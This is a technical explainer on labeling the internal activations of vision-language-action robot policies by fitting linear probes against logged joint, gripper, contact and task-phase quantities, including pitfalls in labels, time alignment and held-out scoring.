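# Labeling robot policy features by regression against logged physical quantities

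## Robot policies, their sensor inputs and the need for physical labels

Labeling by regression attaches physical meanings to the internal signals of a learned robot controller. The controller, called a policy, turns sensor readings and an instruction into movements. When the policy is a neural network, training determines its intermediate steps, which are long lists of unnamed numbers. Researchers run the policy, save these numbers, and fit a simple statistical model that uses them to predict a quantity the robot or its simulator recorded at the same moment, such as the height of the gripper. If the model also predicts well on fresh data, the quantity becomes a candidate label for that part of the network. A good prediction shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the policy uses it. Testing that requires changing the signal and observing the movement.

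Most of the policies in this literature are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images, an instruction and often the robot's own joint readings, and output actions. They reuse techniques from large language models, as the website Construction Physics explains. Companies such as Figure, Unitree and Nvidia build on this design.

### One query through a VLA

π0.5, an open-weight VLA that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025, is a convenient example. At each query it receives images from the robot's cameras, an instruction such as "put away the dishes", and the robot's configuration. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, list joint angles, gripper pose, torso height and base velocity under that last heading. Roboticists call such readings of the robot's own body proprioception, or simply robot state.

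The model first converts all its inputs into tokens. A token is one slot in the sequence that the network processes, and each slot holds a vector of numbers. *π0* (2024), the paper on the predecessor model, uses the word for both discrete items, such as pieces of words, and continuous ones, such as image patches. The model looks up the vector for each piece of text in a table. A vision encoder computes the vector for each image patch, and in many models a small network called a projector then maps that vector into the language model's input space.

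The tokens then pass through the VLM backbone, the part of the VLA that comes from a model pretrained on images and text. The backbone is a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer takes the vectors of all the tokens, combines information across them, and outputs a new vector for each token. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input. With N tokens and d numbers per token, a layer's full output is an N × d table, and researchers often average its rows into a single vector of length d before analyzing it.

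Policies differ in how they generate movement. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a policy that divides each of seven action dimensions into 256 bins and predicts one bin at a time, as a language model predicts words. π0.5 first produces a short text subtask, such as "pick up the plate". An action expert, a smaller set of weights that takes input from the backbone, then generates the movement. It uses flow matching to refine random numbers over several steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then queries the model again.

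A feature is a direction, or a small set of directions, in activation space that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that they fit to predict a quantity from activations while the policy stays frozen. A linear probe estimates the quantity as Wᵀx + b, where x is the activation and W and b are the fitted weights and offset. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) instead call the measured quantity a "feature" and the probe an "observer".

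### How robot state gets in

Images and instructions enter nearly all VLAs by similar routes. Robot state does not, and the route determines what a probe's success can mean.

| Model | Form of the robot state | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None; the model gets one image and the instruction | Nowhere |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Continuous token from a small learned network | The language model's input |
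| SmolVLA | Continuous token from a learned projection | The VLM backbone |
| π0.5 | Numbers rounded into bins and written as text | The VLM backbone, beside the instruction |
| π0 | Token carrying the joint angles | The action expert's weights |
| MolmoBot | Joint angles through a learned projection | The features that the action expert reads |

OpenVLA-OFT, a later adaptation of OpenVLA, uses a two-layer network to map state readings into the language model's embedding space, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). *SmolVLA* (2025), which describes a small open model, reports significantly better performance when state enters the backbone than when it goes straight to the action expert. MolmoBot appends the projected state to the sequence of backbone features, according to *MolmoB0T* (2026). It does this after the backbone has computed those features and before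 they reach the action expert, so the backbone itself never receives the state.

If a probe recovers the arm's position from MolmoBot's backbone activations, the backbone must have computed the position from camera images. In π0.5, the probe may only be reading back a number that was in the prompt, a risk discussed in a later section. Information is also not always easiest to recover from the part of the model that receives it. SmolVLA receives the robot's state through its backbone, but probes in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) recovered the state from the action expert's activations at 4.5 times the backbone's rate.

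Since each interface came inside a different model with different training data, published success rates could not show which one worked best. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, ran the controlled comparison. They started every policy from the same pretrained π0.5 and trained it on simulated kitchen tasks, varying only the handling of a 16-number state: the position and orientation of the end effector (the tool at the end of the arm) and of the mobile base, plus two finger positions. One version had no state. The other five

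- wrote the state into the text prompt,
- placed it in the backbone's input as continuous tokens,
- placed such tokens in the action expert, ahead of the action tokens,
- gave the state a network of its own, or
- used it to rescale the action expert's activations layer by layer.

On 45 short tasks, with 50 attempts at each, the policy without state succeeded 54.6% of the time and the five others between 55.7% and 57.7%. Only the text prompt's 3.1-point gain had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and barely (0.2 to 6.1). The ranking also varied by type of task. The text prompt did best at moving objects, backbone tokens at doors and drawers, and the separate state network at knobs and switches.

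On 20 longer tasks, the amount of history mattered more. With only the current reading, backbone tokens reached 34.4%, while action-expert tokens reached 28.2%, about the same as using no state (28.4%). With the last eight readings, backbone tokens reached 33.8% and action-expert tokens 39.0%. Eight copies of the current reading gave action-expert tokens only 30.8%, so the gain came from information about how the state had changed, not from the extra tokens. Much longer histories lowered performance, most of all on knobs and switches. Most of these figures come from one training run per design, and all come from simulation.

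VLAs may use their state input more than the small gains suggest. The study compares policies trained with state to policies trained without it, and a network can come to depend on an input it could have learned to do without. In a side experiment more relevant to labeling, Zhao and colleagues switched off the state in trained policies and measured how the internal activations changed. The image-token vectors shifted by about 20% in the last six layers when the state entered through the backbone, but the backbone did not change when the state entered through the action expert. An activation on an image token can therefore carry joint readings as well as what the camera shows.

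### Why words run out

Researchers can often name a language model feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by checking which vocabulary entries it makes more likely. They can name image features in a similar way by looking at the pictures, but these methods don't work well on robot state.

The continuous state token of OpenVLA-OFT shows the difficulty. It has the same length as a word's vector and sits in the same sequence, but it has no entry in the vocabulary. A small network computes it from joint readings. That network was trained on robot demonstrations to produce correct actions, not to make the vector resemble a word that describes the arm's pose. Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to pretraining, in which the backbone was trained on vast amounts of vision and language data but no proprioceptive data.

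π0.5 writes the robot's state as text in ordinary vocabulary tokens, which a person can read, but the text gives only bin numbers. To interpret a number as an angle or a position, the reader must know which sensor reading it stands for and where the bins begin and end. OpenVLA's outputs are even harder to interpret. Its 256 action tokens replace the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary, so the original entries are rare text fragments that have nothing to do with the movement.

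Images can't label every feature of a robot policy, because the policy may also respond to sensor readings that images don't show. In an experiment reported in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers turned a simulated robot's wrist joint through a full circle, past its physical limit. The camera images at the end were identical to those at the start, and MolmoBot's backbone returned to exactly the same activation. The action expert's activation changed because it receives the raw joint reading, which differed by a full turn.

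Depth images and additional cameras pose a milder version of the problem. An ordinary second camera poses little difficulty, since OpenVLA-OFT sends its wrist view through the same vision encoder as the main view. *EATR-Stereo* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, instead uses newly trained modules to produce tokens from a stereo camera pair and adds them to those of a frozen pretrained backbone. A person can still look at the two images, but the pair presumably adds information about distance that a single image lacks, and a value in meters describes that better than a caption.

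### The log as a source of meaning

Researchers can also use the robot's log to label a policy's activations. Each time the policy runs, the recording software can store the activation alongside the true value of any quantity the robot or simulator measures. Thousands of these pairs are enough to fit a probe, and the resulting label has units. Buurmeijer and colleagues see the main advantage as being able to score against known values. The alternative, which researchers often use to name the features that sparse autoencoders find without labels, is to collect the episodes in which a feature is most active and guess what they have in common.

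The method works only for quantities that someone recorded or can compute from the records. Buurmeijer and colleagues list the need for labeled data among their own method's limitations. A probe also tests only the quantities that a researcher thought to try, so it will not find anything else the policy tracks.

### MolmoBot and its simulator

Much of the evidence in later sections comes from MolmoBot, a VLA from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained entirely in simulation on 1.7 million demonstrations by scripted planners. *MolmoB0T* reports that the policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real-world pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5.

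The model has two streams, a backbone and an action expert, with 36 layers each. The backbone receives the instruction and images from two cameras, one with an outside view of the workspace and one on the wrist. It normally gets two frames from each camera, the current one and one from eight steps (about half a second) earlier. The action expert receives the joint angles and a set of random numbers, and it refines the random numbers over ten steps into a chunk of 16 actions. The robot executes eight of these actions before the next query. Each layer of the action expert reads from the backbone layer at the same depth, but the backbone does not read from the action expert.

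This architecture makes probe results easier to interpret. Any information the backbone has about the arm comes from pixels. The target object appears only in the images, so any information the action expert has about it must have come through the backbone.

MolmoBot runs in MolmoSpaces (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 objects prepared for several physics simulators. The simulator tracks the exact position of every object and registers every contact. The training data already include joint positions and velocities, gripper and object poses, a grasp indicator and the current phase of the scripted planner. Many of these quantities are privileged, meaning that the simulator records them exactly but the policy never receives them. The next section describes how researchers turn such records into labels.

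Experimenters can also stop an episode, move the object to another spot or push it against the fingers before the robot has reached for it, and record how the activations change. Such a state is somewhat artificial, because on the first query after the change the backbone gets only the current frames, without the earlier ones it usually has.

Many studies also take episodes from LIBERO, a benchmark of 130 simulated manipulation tasks, and DROID, a collection of about 76,000 episodes (some 350 hours) that people recorded with real robot arms in 564 environments. DROID logs the arm's joints and gripper but not exact object positions, and nobody can move an object in a finished recording. When *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* repeated its MolmoBot analyses on DROID, it had to replace the distance to the object with the distance to where the gripper eventually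 closed.

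## Turning robot and simulator logs into labels

A probe needs one target value for every activation, and the log rarely holds that value ready to use. Researchers have to choose its source, its coordinate frame and number format, and which moment it describes, so two labels with the same name can represent different things.

### What the logs contain

A measured value comes from a sensor, such as the encoder that reads a joint's angle. A commanded value is what a controller or a human operator asked the robot to do. A computed value comes from applying a formula to other readings. Simulators add privileged values, such as exact object positions.

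DROID's *Exploring the Dataset* describes a real-robot log that stores the robot's state separately from its commands. At each step, the state consists of seven joint positions, a six-number Cartesian position and one gripper position. The commands include positions and velocities for the joints, end effector and gripper. This release has no measured velocities and no field for contact or task phase. Hugging Face's *DROID* describes another version, which Nvidia converted from the raw recordings to a different format in April 2026. It has 15 frames a second and adds joint velocities, computed torques and measured motor torques to the robot's state.

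Simulated datasets usually record more quantities than real-robot datasets. For example, TensorFlow's documentation for *robomimic mg*, a set of simulated demonstrations, lists the end effector's linear and angular velocity and ten numbers describing the object.

| Quantity | In DROID | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | Measured | Exact |
| End-effector position and orientation | Computed from joint angles | Exact |
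| Velocity | Commanded; joint velocities also in the raw recordings | Exact |
| Gripper aperture | Measured and commanded | Exact and commanded |
| Contact | Not recorded | Privileged; a rule applied to contact force |
| Distance to target | Replaced by distance to the grasp point | Privileged; computed from two positions |
| Task phase | A rule applied to gripper position | A rule applied to gripper command and object position |
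| Progress | Computed from the step number | Computed from the step number |

Field descriptions can also be wrong. DROID describes its default action as six joint velocities and a gripper position, but the arm has seven joints. Hugging Face lists seven numbers for the commanded gripper velocity, while the original schema has one. Plotting a few episodes before fitting anything should catch most such errors.

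### Joint angles and end-effector position

Joint angles are the most direct labels, because a sensor measures each one. They also contain information that the gripper's pose lacks, since an arm with seven joints can move its elbow while holding the gripper still.

Robots usually have no sensor for the gripper's position, so software computes it from the joint angles and a geometric model of the arm, a calculation called forward kinematics. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* labels DROID frames this way. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) do the same for an arm of the Mobile ALOHA robot in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. An error in one joint angle causes a larger position error the farther the gripper is from that joint. For example, a 0.1° error at the shoulder shifts the computed position of a gripper 80 cm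 away by 1.4 mm. The label also depends on which point counts as the gripper. The offset from the wrist flange to the fingertips turns with the hand, so adding a constant to a flange label does not give a fingertip label.

A position needs a coordinate frame as well. The MolmoBot labels in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* give the gripper and the object in the robot's base frame, with the origin at the foot of the arm. The alternative is a camera frame. Sample code on Hugging Face converts DROID's gripper position from one to the other and then to a pixel:

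p_cam = R p_base + t, and (u, v) = the first two entries of K p_cam divided by the third.

R and t describe the camera's orientation and position relative to the base, and K describes its lens and sensor. The division discards depth, so every point along one line of sight gets the same pixel label.

The choice of frame matters most for a backbone that receives images but no joint readings. To predict a base-frame position across scenes, it must also infer where the camera is, and DROID's operators chose new camera views whenever they moved to a new scene. Activations that score poorly on a base-frame label might still predict a camera-frame label well. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so the gripper's position in that camera's frame barely changes and is useless as a label, while an object's position in that frame is its offset from the hand.

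Any error in the camera's calibration carries over into camera-frame labels. A 1° error in the camera's orientation shifts a point one meter away by about 17 mm. DROID's operators calibrated their cameras with a checkerboard, and Hugging Face points to a later release with improved calibrations.

Base-frame height has a different weakness. For an object resting on a table, it indicates little more than which scene the object is in, because table height varies between scenes but not within them. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* therefore also reports scores after subtracting each scene's mean position.

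### Orientation

Logs often store orientation as roll, pitch and yaw, three rotations about successive axes known as Euler angles. Each angle runs from −180° to 180° or a similar range, and jumps from one end of the range to the other when the rotation passes the limit. Orientations of 179° and −179° are 2° apart, but their labels differ by 358°. If a probe predicts 181° where the log has −179°, the two angles are the same, but a squared-error fit treats the prediction as off by 360°. These jumps can be common, because in some conventions a gripper pointing straight down, the usual pose for picking things up from a table, has a roll of 180°.

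For a single angle θ, predicting cos θ and sin θ instead of θ avoids the jump at ±180°. At 179° they are −0.9998 and 0.0175, and at −179° they are −0.9998 and −0.0175, so nearby orientations get similar labels. The two predictions may not lie exactly on the unit circle, but the two-argument arctangent still converts them to an angle.

A 3 × 3 rotation matrix can describe a full orientation. Its first two columns give a six-number target without jumps, and they determine the third column. Quaternions, the four-number format in robomimic, also avoid the jump at 180°. But a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, so the sign in a log can flip between two nearly identical poses.

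A joint angle is another distinct label because it does not wrap around. MolmoBot's wrist joint turns from −172.8° to 172.8°, so its two ends are 345.6° apart as joint readings but only about 14° apart as physical poses. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes wrist orientation by the joint angle in controlled sweeps, the six matrix entries in simulated episodes, and the sine and cosine of the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis on DROID. Scores for these targets are not directly comparable.

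Buurmeijer and colleagues use roll, pitch and yaw as targets for orientation. Their best probes reach an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.81 to 1.00 for position but 0.53 to 0.99 for orientation, depending on the model and dataset. Jumps in the angles may explain part of the gap, which would point to a flaw in the labels rather than in the activations.

### Velocity and label noise

When a log has no measured velocity, researchers can subtract successive positions and divide by the time between them. This amplifies noise. Suppose that each position reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and that the log has 15 readings a second. The variances of the two errors add:

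- error in the difference: √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 mm
- error in the velocity: 1.41 mm × 15 per second ≈ 21 mm/s

At 30 readings a second, the velocity error would double to 42 mm/s, because the same position error is divided by half the time. A constant position error doesn't affect the velocity, because it cancels in the subtraction.

Label noise also limits the score any probe can reach. If the true velocities in a dataset have a standard deviation of 50 mm/s, their variance is 2,500, and the noise adds 450 to that. A probe that predicted the true velocity perfectly would get an R² of 2,500 / 2,950, or 0.85. Subtracting readings eight steps apart cuts the error to 2.7 mm/s, but the label is then an average over half a second, which blurs the moment when the arm stops.

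Commanded velocity has no sensor noise, but it can differ from the arm's actual velocity. An arm pressing against a table may be commanded downward without moving. DROID's commands come from human operators, so a researcher who feeds DROID frames to a policy can use either the operator's command or the policy's own output as the label. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* fits its gripper probes on DROID to predict each model's own command, while Buurmeijer and colleagues take their action labels from the datasets. They find actions harder to predict than states and observe that real-world action targets are intrinsically noisier, so a lower R² does not by itself mean that the activations contain less linear information.

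### Gripper aperture

The difference between measured and commanded values is easiest to see when the gripper holds something. If it closes on a block 40 mm wide, the command is "closed" for the whole grasp, but the fingers stop 40 mm apart. The measured aperture therefore depends on the object's width, and it lags behind the command because the fingers need time to move. A feature that follows the command may reflect a decision to grasp, while one that follows the measured aperture may reflect camera or joint sensor input.

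Buurmeijer and colleagues list the state as a normalized aperture, but they predict both the state and the command with two-way classifiers. This makes the two scores comparable but discards the information about width.

Numerical conventions for the gripper also differ. In DROID, a measured gripper position of zero means "open". MolmoBot's command is +1 to close and −1 to open, while the command for MolmoAct2, a related model, ranges from 0 to 1. Robomimic stores a separate position for each of the two fingers, which researchers must combine. Reversing the sign changes "opens the gripper" to "closes the gripper" in the label without changing the probe's R².

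### Contact and distance to the target

In practice, a contact label comes from a rule rather than a direct reading. For MolmoBot, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* counts a state as contact if any part of the gripper touches the target object with nonzero force. This includes a light brush with the outside of a finger but excludes a firm grip on the wrong object. Elsewhere, to identify when a grasp becomes stable, the paper requires contact at three consecutive queries and, where a lift occurs, a rise of at least 2 cm.

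Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, label separately whether the robot has touched, grasped, lifted or carried an object. Their simulators supply these labels directly. On a physical robot, they derive the labels from the arm's kinematics, the hand's joint sensors and a depth camera, using an object detector and a segmentation model to mark which pixels belong to each object. They count an object as carried only when its visible bottom edge has risen at least 5 cm, and they leave a label unknown wherever measurement error could reverse it. A human check of 30 demonstrations found no wrong labels. However, the frames with unknown labels probably cluster around the moments when contact begins and ends, and the policy still has to handle them, so scores on the remaining frames may be somewhat too high.

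The measured motor torques in DROID's raw recordings are another possible sign of contact. They also change with gravity and acceleration, so a contact label would need a model of the arm to separate out those effects.

Distance to the target is the straight-line distance between the gripper and the object, so computing it requires the object's position. It is measured between a reference point on each, so it may not be zero when the fingers touch a large object. For DROID, the stand-in is the distance to where the gripper later begins to close. This distance reaches zero when closing begins, even if the fingers miss the object, and is undefined afterwards. It also requires later parts of the recording, so it can label past episodes but cannot be computed while the robot runs.

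### Task phase

The scripted planners that generated MolmoBot's training data record their own phase, but no planner runs when the policy controls the robot, so researchers have to define phases for those episodes. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* applies one set of rules to simulated episodes and a cruder set to DROID, where only the measured gripper position is available.

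| Phase | MolmoBot in simulation | DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Until four steps before the first command to close the gripper | Until the gripper starts to close |
| Grasp | From then until transport begins, including failed grasps and retries | Until the gripper reaches 90% of its holding value |
| Transport | From when the object, held after the final close, has risen 3 mm | While the gripper stays at that level |
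| Place | From the start of the object's last unbroken descent of at least 1 cm before its release onto the receptacle, or from the release if there is no such descent, to the end of the episode | The six queries (3.2 seconds) after the gripper leaves that level |

The simulation and DROID versions label some of the same moments differently. When the robot lowers an object toward a plate, the simulation label is "place", but the DROID label is "transport" until the fingers open. The "grasp" label begins about a quarter of a second before the closing command in simulation, but only after the fingers have moved on DROID. If an object slips out of the fingers, they close further and the DROID label remains "transport". Restricting the analysis to recordings with a single grasp and release avoids some of these cases. The DROID rule also ignores brief closures that stay below 30% of the holding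 value.

Changing a threshold also moves the boundaries. If an arm lifts an object at 10 cm per second, raising the transport threshold from 3 mm to the 5 cm that Ahmed and colleagues use for carrying would delay the start of transport by about half a second, or roughly one MolmoBot query.

Both sets of rules depend on later events in the episode. An annotator can assign "transport" only after the episode ends, when it is clear which closing of the gripper was the final one. The policy doesn't have this information while it is acting, so a probe's errors near a boundary may come from the label's dependence on the future rather than from poor information in the network.

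### Progress and key moments

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, label each step with the share of the episode that remains:

τ = 1 − t/T,

where t is the current step and T is the last one. Despite its name, this progress label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. It needs no sensor, which makes it cheap to compute for any recorded demonstration. However, it measures time and not what the robot has achieved. Five seconds into a 20-second demonstration τ is 0.75, and five seconds into a 10-second one it is 0.5, even if both robots have just grasped the object. A pause lowers τ although nothing has happened, and an attempt that never succeeds has no natural T.

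The definition doesn't work when the instruction changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues also showed the policy frames from one task with the instruction for another, such as "put the apple onto the plate" during a recording with a pear. They could not determine progress on the new task, so they assigned τ = 1.0, as if there had been none. They give this noisy substitute as one reason the probe trained on these examples had a low R² (0.33 on ordinary episodes).

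Another approach is to look for key moments in the robot's path. Jin and colleagues use Automatic Waypoint Extraction, which finds the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay within 0.05 of the recorded end-effector path at every step, in the units of the position log. Episodes have about four or five such points on three of the LIBERO task suites, and six or seven on the suite with the longest tasks. They then group similar points within each task by camera image, robot state and time elapsed, and keep the groups that occur in at least half of the episodes.

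The resulting events do not depend on the activations that researchers later compare with them, and nobody has to define phases in advance. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss any event that leaves the arm's path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

Some labels cover a whole episode. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed formulas to the action trajectories in BridgeV2, a collection of real-robot recordings, to find properties such as a nearly straight path or a gripper that closes late. These labels can show how "push" differs from "pick up", but they do not record what was happening when a given activation occurred.

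### Matching labels to activations in time

A policy that outputs action chunks computes one set of activations for many time steps. For MolmoBot at step t, a label can describe the past (average velocity over the eight steps between its two camera frames), the present (the gripper's position at t) or the future (one of the 16 commands in the chunk). Ahmed and colleagues separate "state concepts", such as an object in the gripper, from "decision concepts", such as a gripper about to close.

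For future labels, Buurmeijer and colleagues average the commands over the chunk, except for OpenVLA, which outputs a single step. The same label name therefore covers a longer stretch of movement in some models than in others. Averaging can also erase the event of interest. If the gripper command switches from −1 to +1 halfway through a chunk, the average is 0, which means neither open nor closed.

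The action expert has a separate token for each command, which allows a finer match. Jin and colleagues pair the token at position j of the chunk with environment step t + j. This works on their physical robot because it executes all 50 commands, at 30 a second, before the next query. The same formula would mislabel the second half of each MolmoBot chunk, because the robot discards those eight commands. Its movement at step t + 12, for example, results from the next query. Ahmed and colleagues also label decisions separately for each of the ten steps in π0.5's chunk.

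Flow matching adds another index, the refinement step. Each step produces a separate activation for the same token, and all of these activations get the same physical label. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* mostly uses the activations from the last step.

Small alignment errors can affect labels more than sensor noise does. If an arm moves at 100 mm/s and the log has 15 readings a second, an error of one step shifts the position label by 7 mm, and an error of eight steps shifts it by 53 mm.

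### Re-running an episode

Researchers who decide to study another layer after collecting their episodes can't safely re-run the policy from the same starting conditions, save the missing activations and reuse the old labels, because the new episodes may differ from the originals. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* re-ran 299 simulated episodes in the same houses with the same random seeds to obtain backbone activations for its contact analysis. In 259 of them, the simulator picked a different target object.

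The runs would have diverged even with the right object. The policy computes in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits, and rounding varies slightly between repeated runs. A slightly different command leads to a slightly different image at the next query, and the differences can grow. The researchers therefore computed new contact labels from each re-run. When they re-simulated successful episodes in a separate experiment on phase, some of the repeats failed.

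Recorded data such as DROID do not have this problem, because the policy's output has no effect on the next frame. Researchers can pass the same images through the network repeatedly and keep the labels that describe the robot and the scene. Labels based on the policy's own commands still have to come from the same pass as the activations, because the action expert starts from new random numbers each time unless the researcher fixes them.

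## Fitting and scoring a probe for a physical quantity

Once every stored activation has a label, researchers can fit a probe by linear regression, with a safeguard against overfitting, and measure how well it predicts the labels. The tokens the probe reads, the layer the researchers report, and the data they hold out for testing affect the score at least as much as the regression does.

### The procedure

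1. Run the policy with its weights frozen, in a simulator or on recorded frames.
2. At each query, store the activations together with the label.
3. Set aside whole episodes or whole scenes for scoring.
4. Choose a layer and a group of tokens, such as the image patches or the words of the instruction.
5. Pool the chosen tokens, usually by averaging them, to get one vector per query.
6. Standardize each number in that vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed without the held-out data.
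7. Fit the probe on the remaining data.
8. Predict the held-out labels and compute the score.

Researchers usually repeat steps 4 to 8 for many layers and sometimes for several groups of tokens. Some skip step 6. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, fitted their probes to OpenVLA's raw activations and found that the fit converged well without that step.

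### Choosing tokens and a layer

Pooling activations across tokens keeps the probe small. Without pooling, the last layer of OpenVLA-OFT produces 229,376 numbers per query, from 56 action tokens with 4,096 numbers each. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) kept all the tokens but had only 788 robot states for training, so they compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Their probes for the coordinates of two mugs reached R² values from 0.58 to 0.97 on held-out episodes.

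Averaging is more common. Buurmeijer and colleagues average over all of the backbone's tokens and say they assume this preserves most of the relevant information. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) averages over the image patches.

Averaging token vectors discards their order, so a probe on the mean can recover an object's position only if the vectors themselves encode it. Averaging also shrinks a signal on one of 256 tokens to 1/256 of its size, and a few tokens with very long vectors can dominate the mean. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* ran three models on DROID and, for two of them, scaled each backbone token to unit length before averaging.

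To choose a layer, researchers typically fit one probe per layer and compare the scores. Lu and colleagues did this for all 33 of OpenVLA's hidden states. They expected early layers to encode relations between objects and later layers to encode what the robot was doing, but accuracy was high for both across most layers.

The best-scoring layer isn't always the most useful one. When Bhardwaj and colleagues probed π0.5 for task progress, the first layer of the language model gave an R² of 0.95. But that probe's output barely changed when they swapped the object named in the instruction, so they used layer 10 for their language tests.

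### Ridge regression and R²

For a linear probe, Wᵀx + b, ordinary least squares chooses the weights W and offset b that minimize the squared error. With thousands of numbers per activation and fewer examples than that, some choice of weights will usually reproduce every label exactly, even if the labels are random. Ridge regression counters this by adding a penalty on large weights:

minimize Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Wᵀxᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

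Here xᵢ is the activation for example i, yᵢ is its label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let X hold the activations in rows and Y the labels, both with their means subtracted. The solution is then

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY, with b = ȳ − Wᵀx̄,

where I is the identity matrix and x̄ and ȳ are the means. Researchers choose λ by trying several values on part of the fitting data. Molinari and colleagues use a related method, the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. They split their data three ways, to fit the probe, tune the penalty and compute the final score.

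R² compares the probe's squared error with that of always predicting the mean:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction. A perfect probe scores 1. On held-out data the score can be negative, which means that the probe did worse than the mean.

For example, suppose each activation is a single number and the gripper was open 0, 4 and 8 cm at three queries. After centering, the activations are (−1, 0, 1) and the apertures are (−4, 0, 4) cm. Then XᵀX = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and XᵀY = 4 + 0 + 4 = 8.

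- Without a penalty, the weight is 8 / 2 = 4, and the probe fits all three points exactly.
- With λ = 1, the weight is 8 / (2 + 1) = 2.67, and the predictions are (−2.67, 0, 2.67) cm.

The penalized probe is off by 1.33 cm at both ends, so

R² = 1 − (1.33² + 0² + 1.33²) / (4² + 0² + 4²) = 1 − 3.56 / 32 = 0.89.

The predictions still correlate perfectly with the labels. The penalty pulls the predictions toward the mean, and this error in scale lowers R² but doesn't affect correlation.

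The example also shows why standardizing matters. If the same activations were ten times larger, (−10, 0, 10), XᵀX would be 200. A penalty of 1 would have almost no effect, and R² would round to 1.00. Without standardizing, the penalty most affects whichever activation numbers are small.

### Binary and categorical labels

For a label with two values, such as contact, logistic regression turns the linear prediction into a probability:

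p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀx + b))

Fitting a contact probe means choosing the weights that minimize the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over the examples, where y is 1 for contact and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of contact. The loss is largest for confident wrong predictions.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) instead assumes that the activations in each class are normally distributed, with the same covariance matrix Σ for every class. For two classes with means μ₀ and μ₁, the weights are w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which is the direction from one mean to the other, adjusted for how the activations vary within each class. Both methods extend to labels with more than two values.

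| Label | Example | Probe | Usual score | Score without information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Gripper height | Ridge regression | R² | 0 |
| Binary | Contact | Logistic regression or LDA | Accuracy | Share of the more common class |
| Binary | Contact | Logistic regression or LDA | AUC | 0.5 |
| Categorical | Task phase | Multi-class version of either | Balanced accuracy | 1 / number of classes |

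In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, an LDA probe on MolmoBot's backbone detected contact with 91.3% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common class. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random contact state higher than a random state without contact, was 0.954. Another LDA probe, on the action expert, identified the task phase with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.92, compared with 0.25 for chance.

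Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often each label is true. Lu and colleagues report accuracies above 0.90 across most layers after dropping labels that were true in under 1% or over 99% of the frames used for fitting. A label that is true in 2% of frames passes this filter, and a probe that always predicts "false" would be 98% accurate on it.

### Holding out episodes and scenes

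Successive frames of an episode have nearly the same image, activation and label. If researchers split frames at random into fitting and test sets, most test frames will have a near copy in the fitting set. A probe with thousands of weights can then score well by interpolating between neighboring frames, even if it predicts poorly on new episodes.

*Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how dividing data by frame can inflate a probe's score. The paper tests robot world models, which predict the encoding of the next camera frame from the current one and an action. Its simulated frames have no motion blur, so a single frame contains no information about speed. An early version of the test, which divided the data by frame, nevertheless gave an R² of about 0.86 for velocity. When the data were divided by episode instead, velocity probes on four published models scored slightly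 below zero, while position probes on the same encodings reached 0.94 to 0.98. Position is visible in each frame, so the position probes did not depend on having neighboring frames in the training data.

Separate episodes can still share a room, a table and a camera position. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured the effect of such overlap on a different task, separating the surface colors in an image from the lighting. The quality score was 17.65 decibels when frames were divided randomly, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes. Testing on later frames therefore removed only about a quarter of the inflation caused by random division.

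For its simulated data, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* divides the houses into five groups, fits the probe on four and scores it on the fifth, repeating until each group has been the test set. On DROID it holds out episodes but not rooms, so the same room can appear in both the training and test data.

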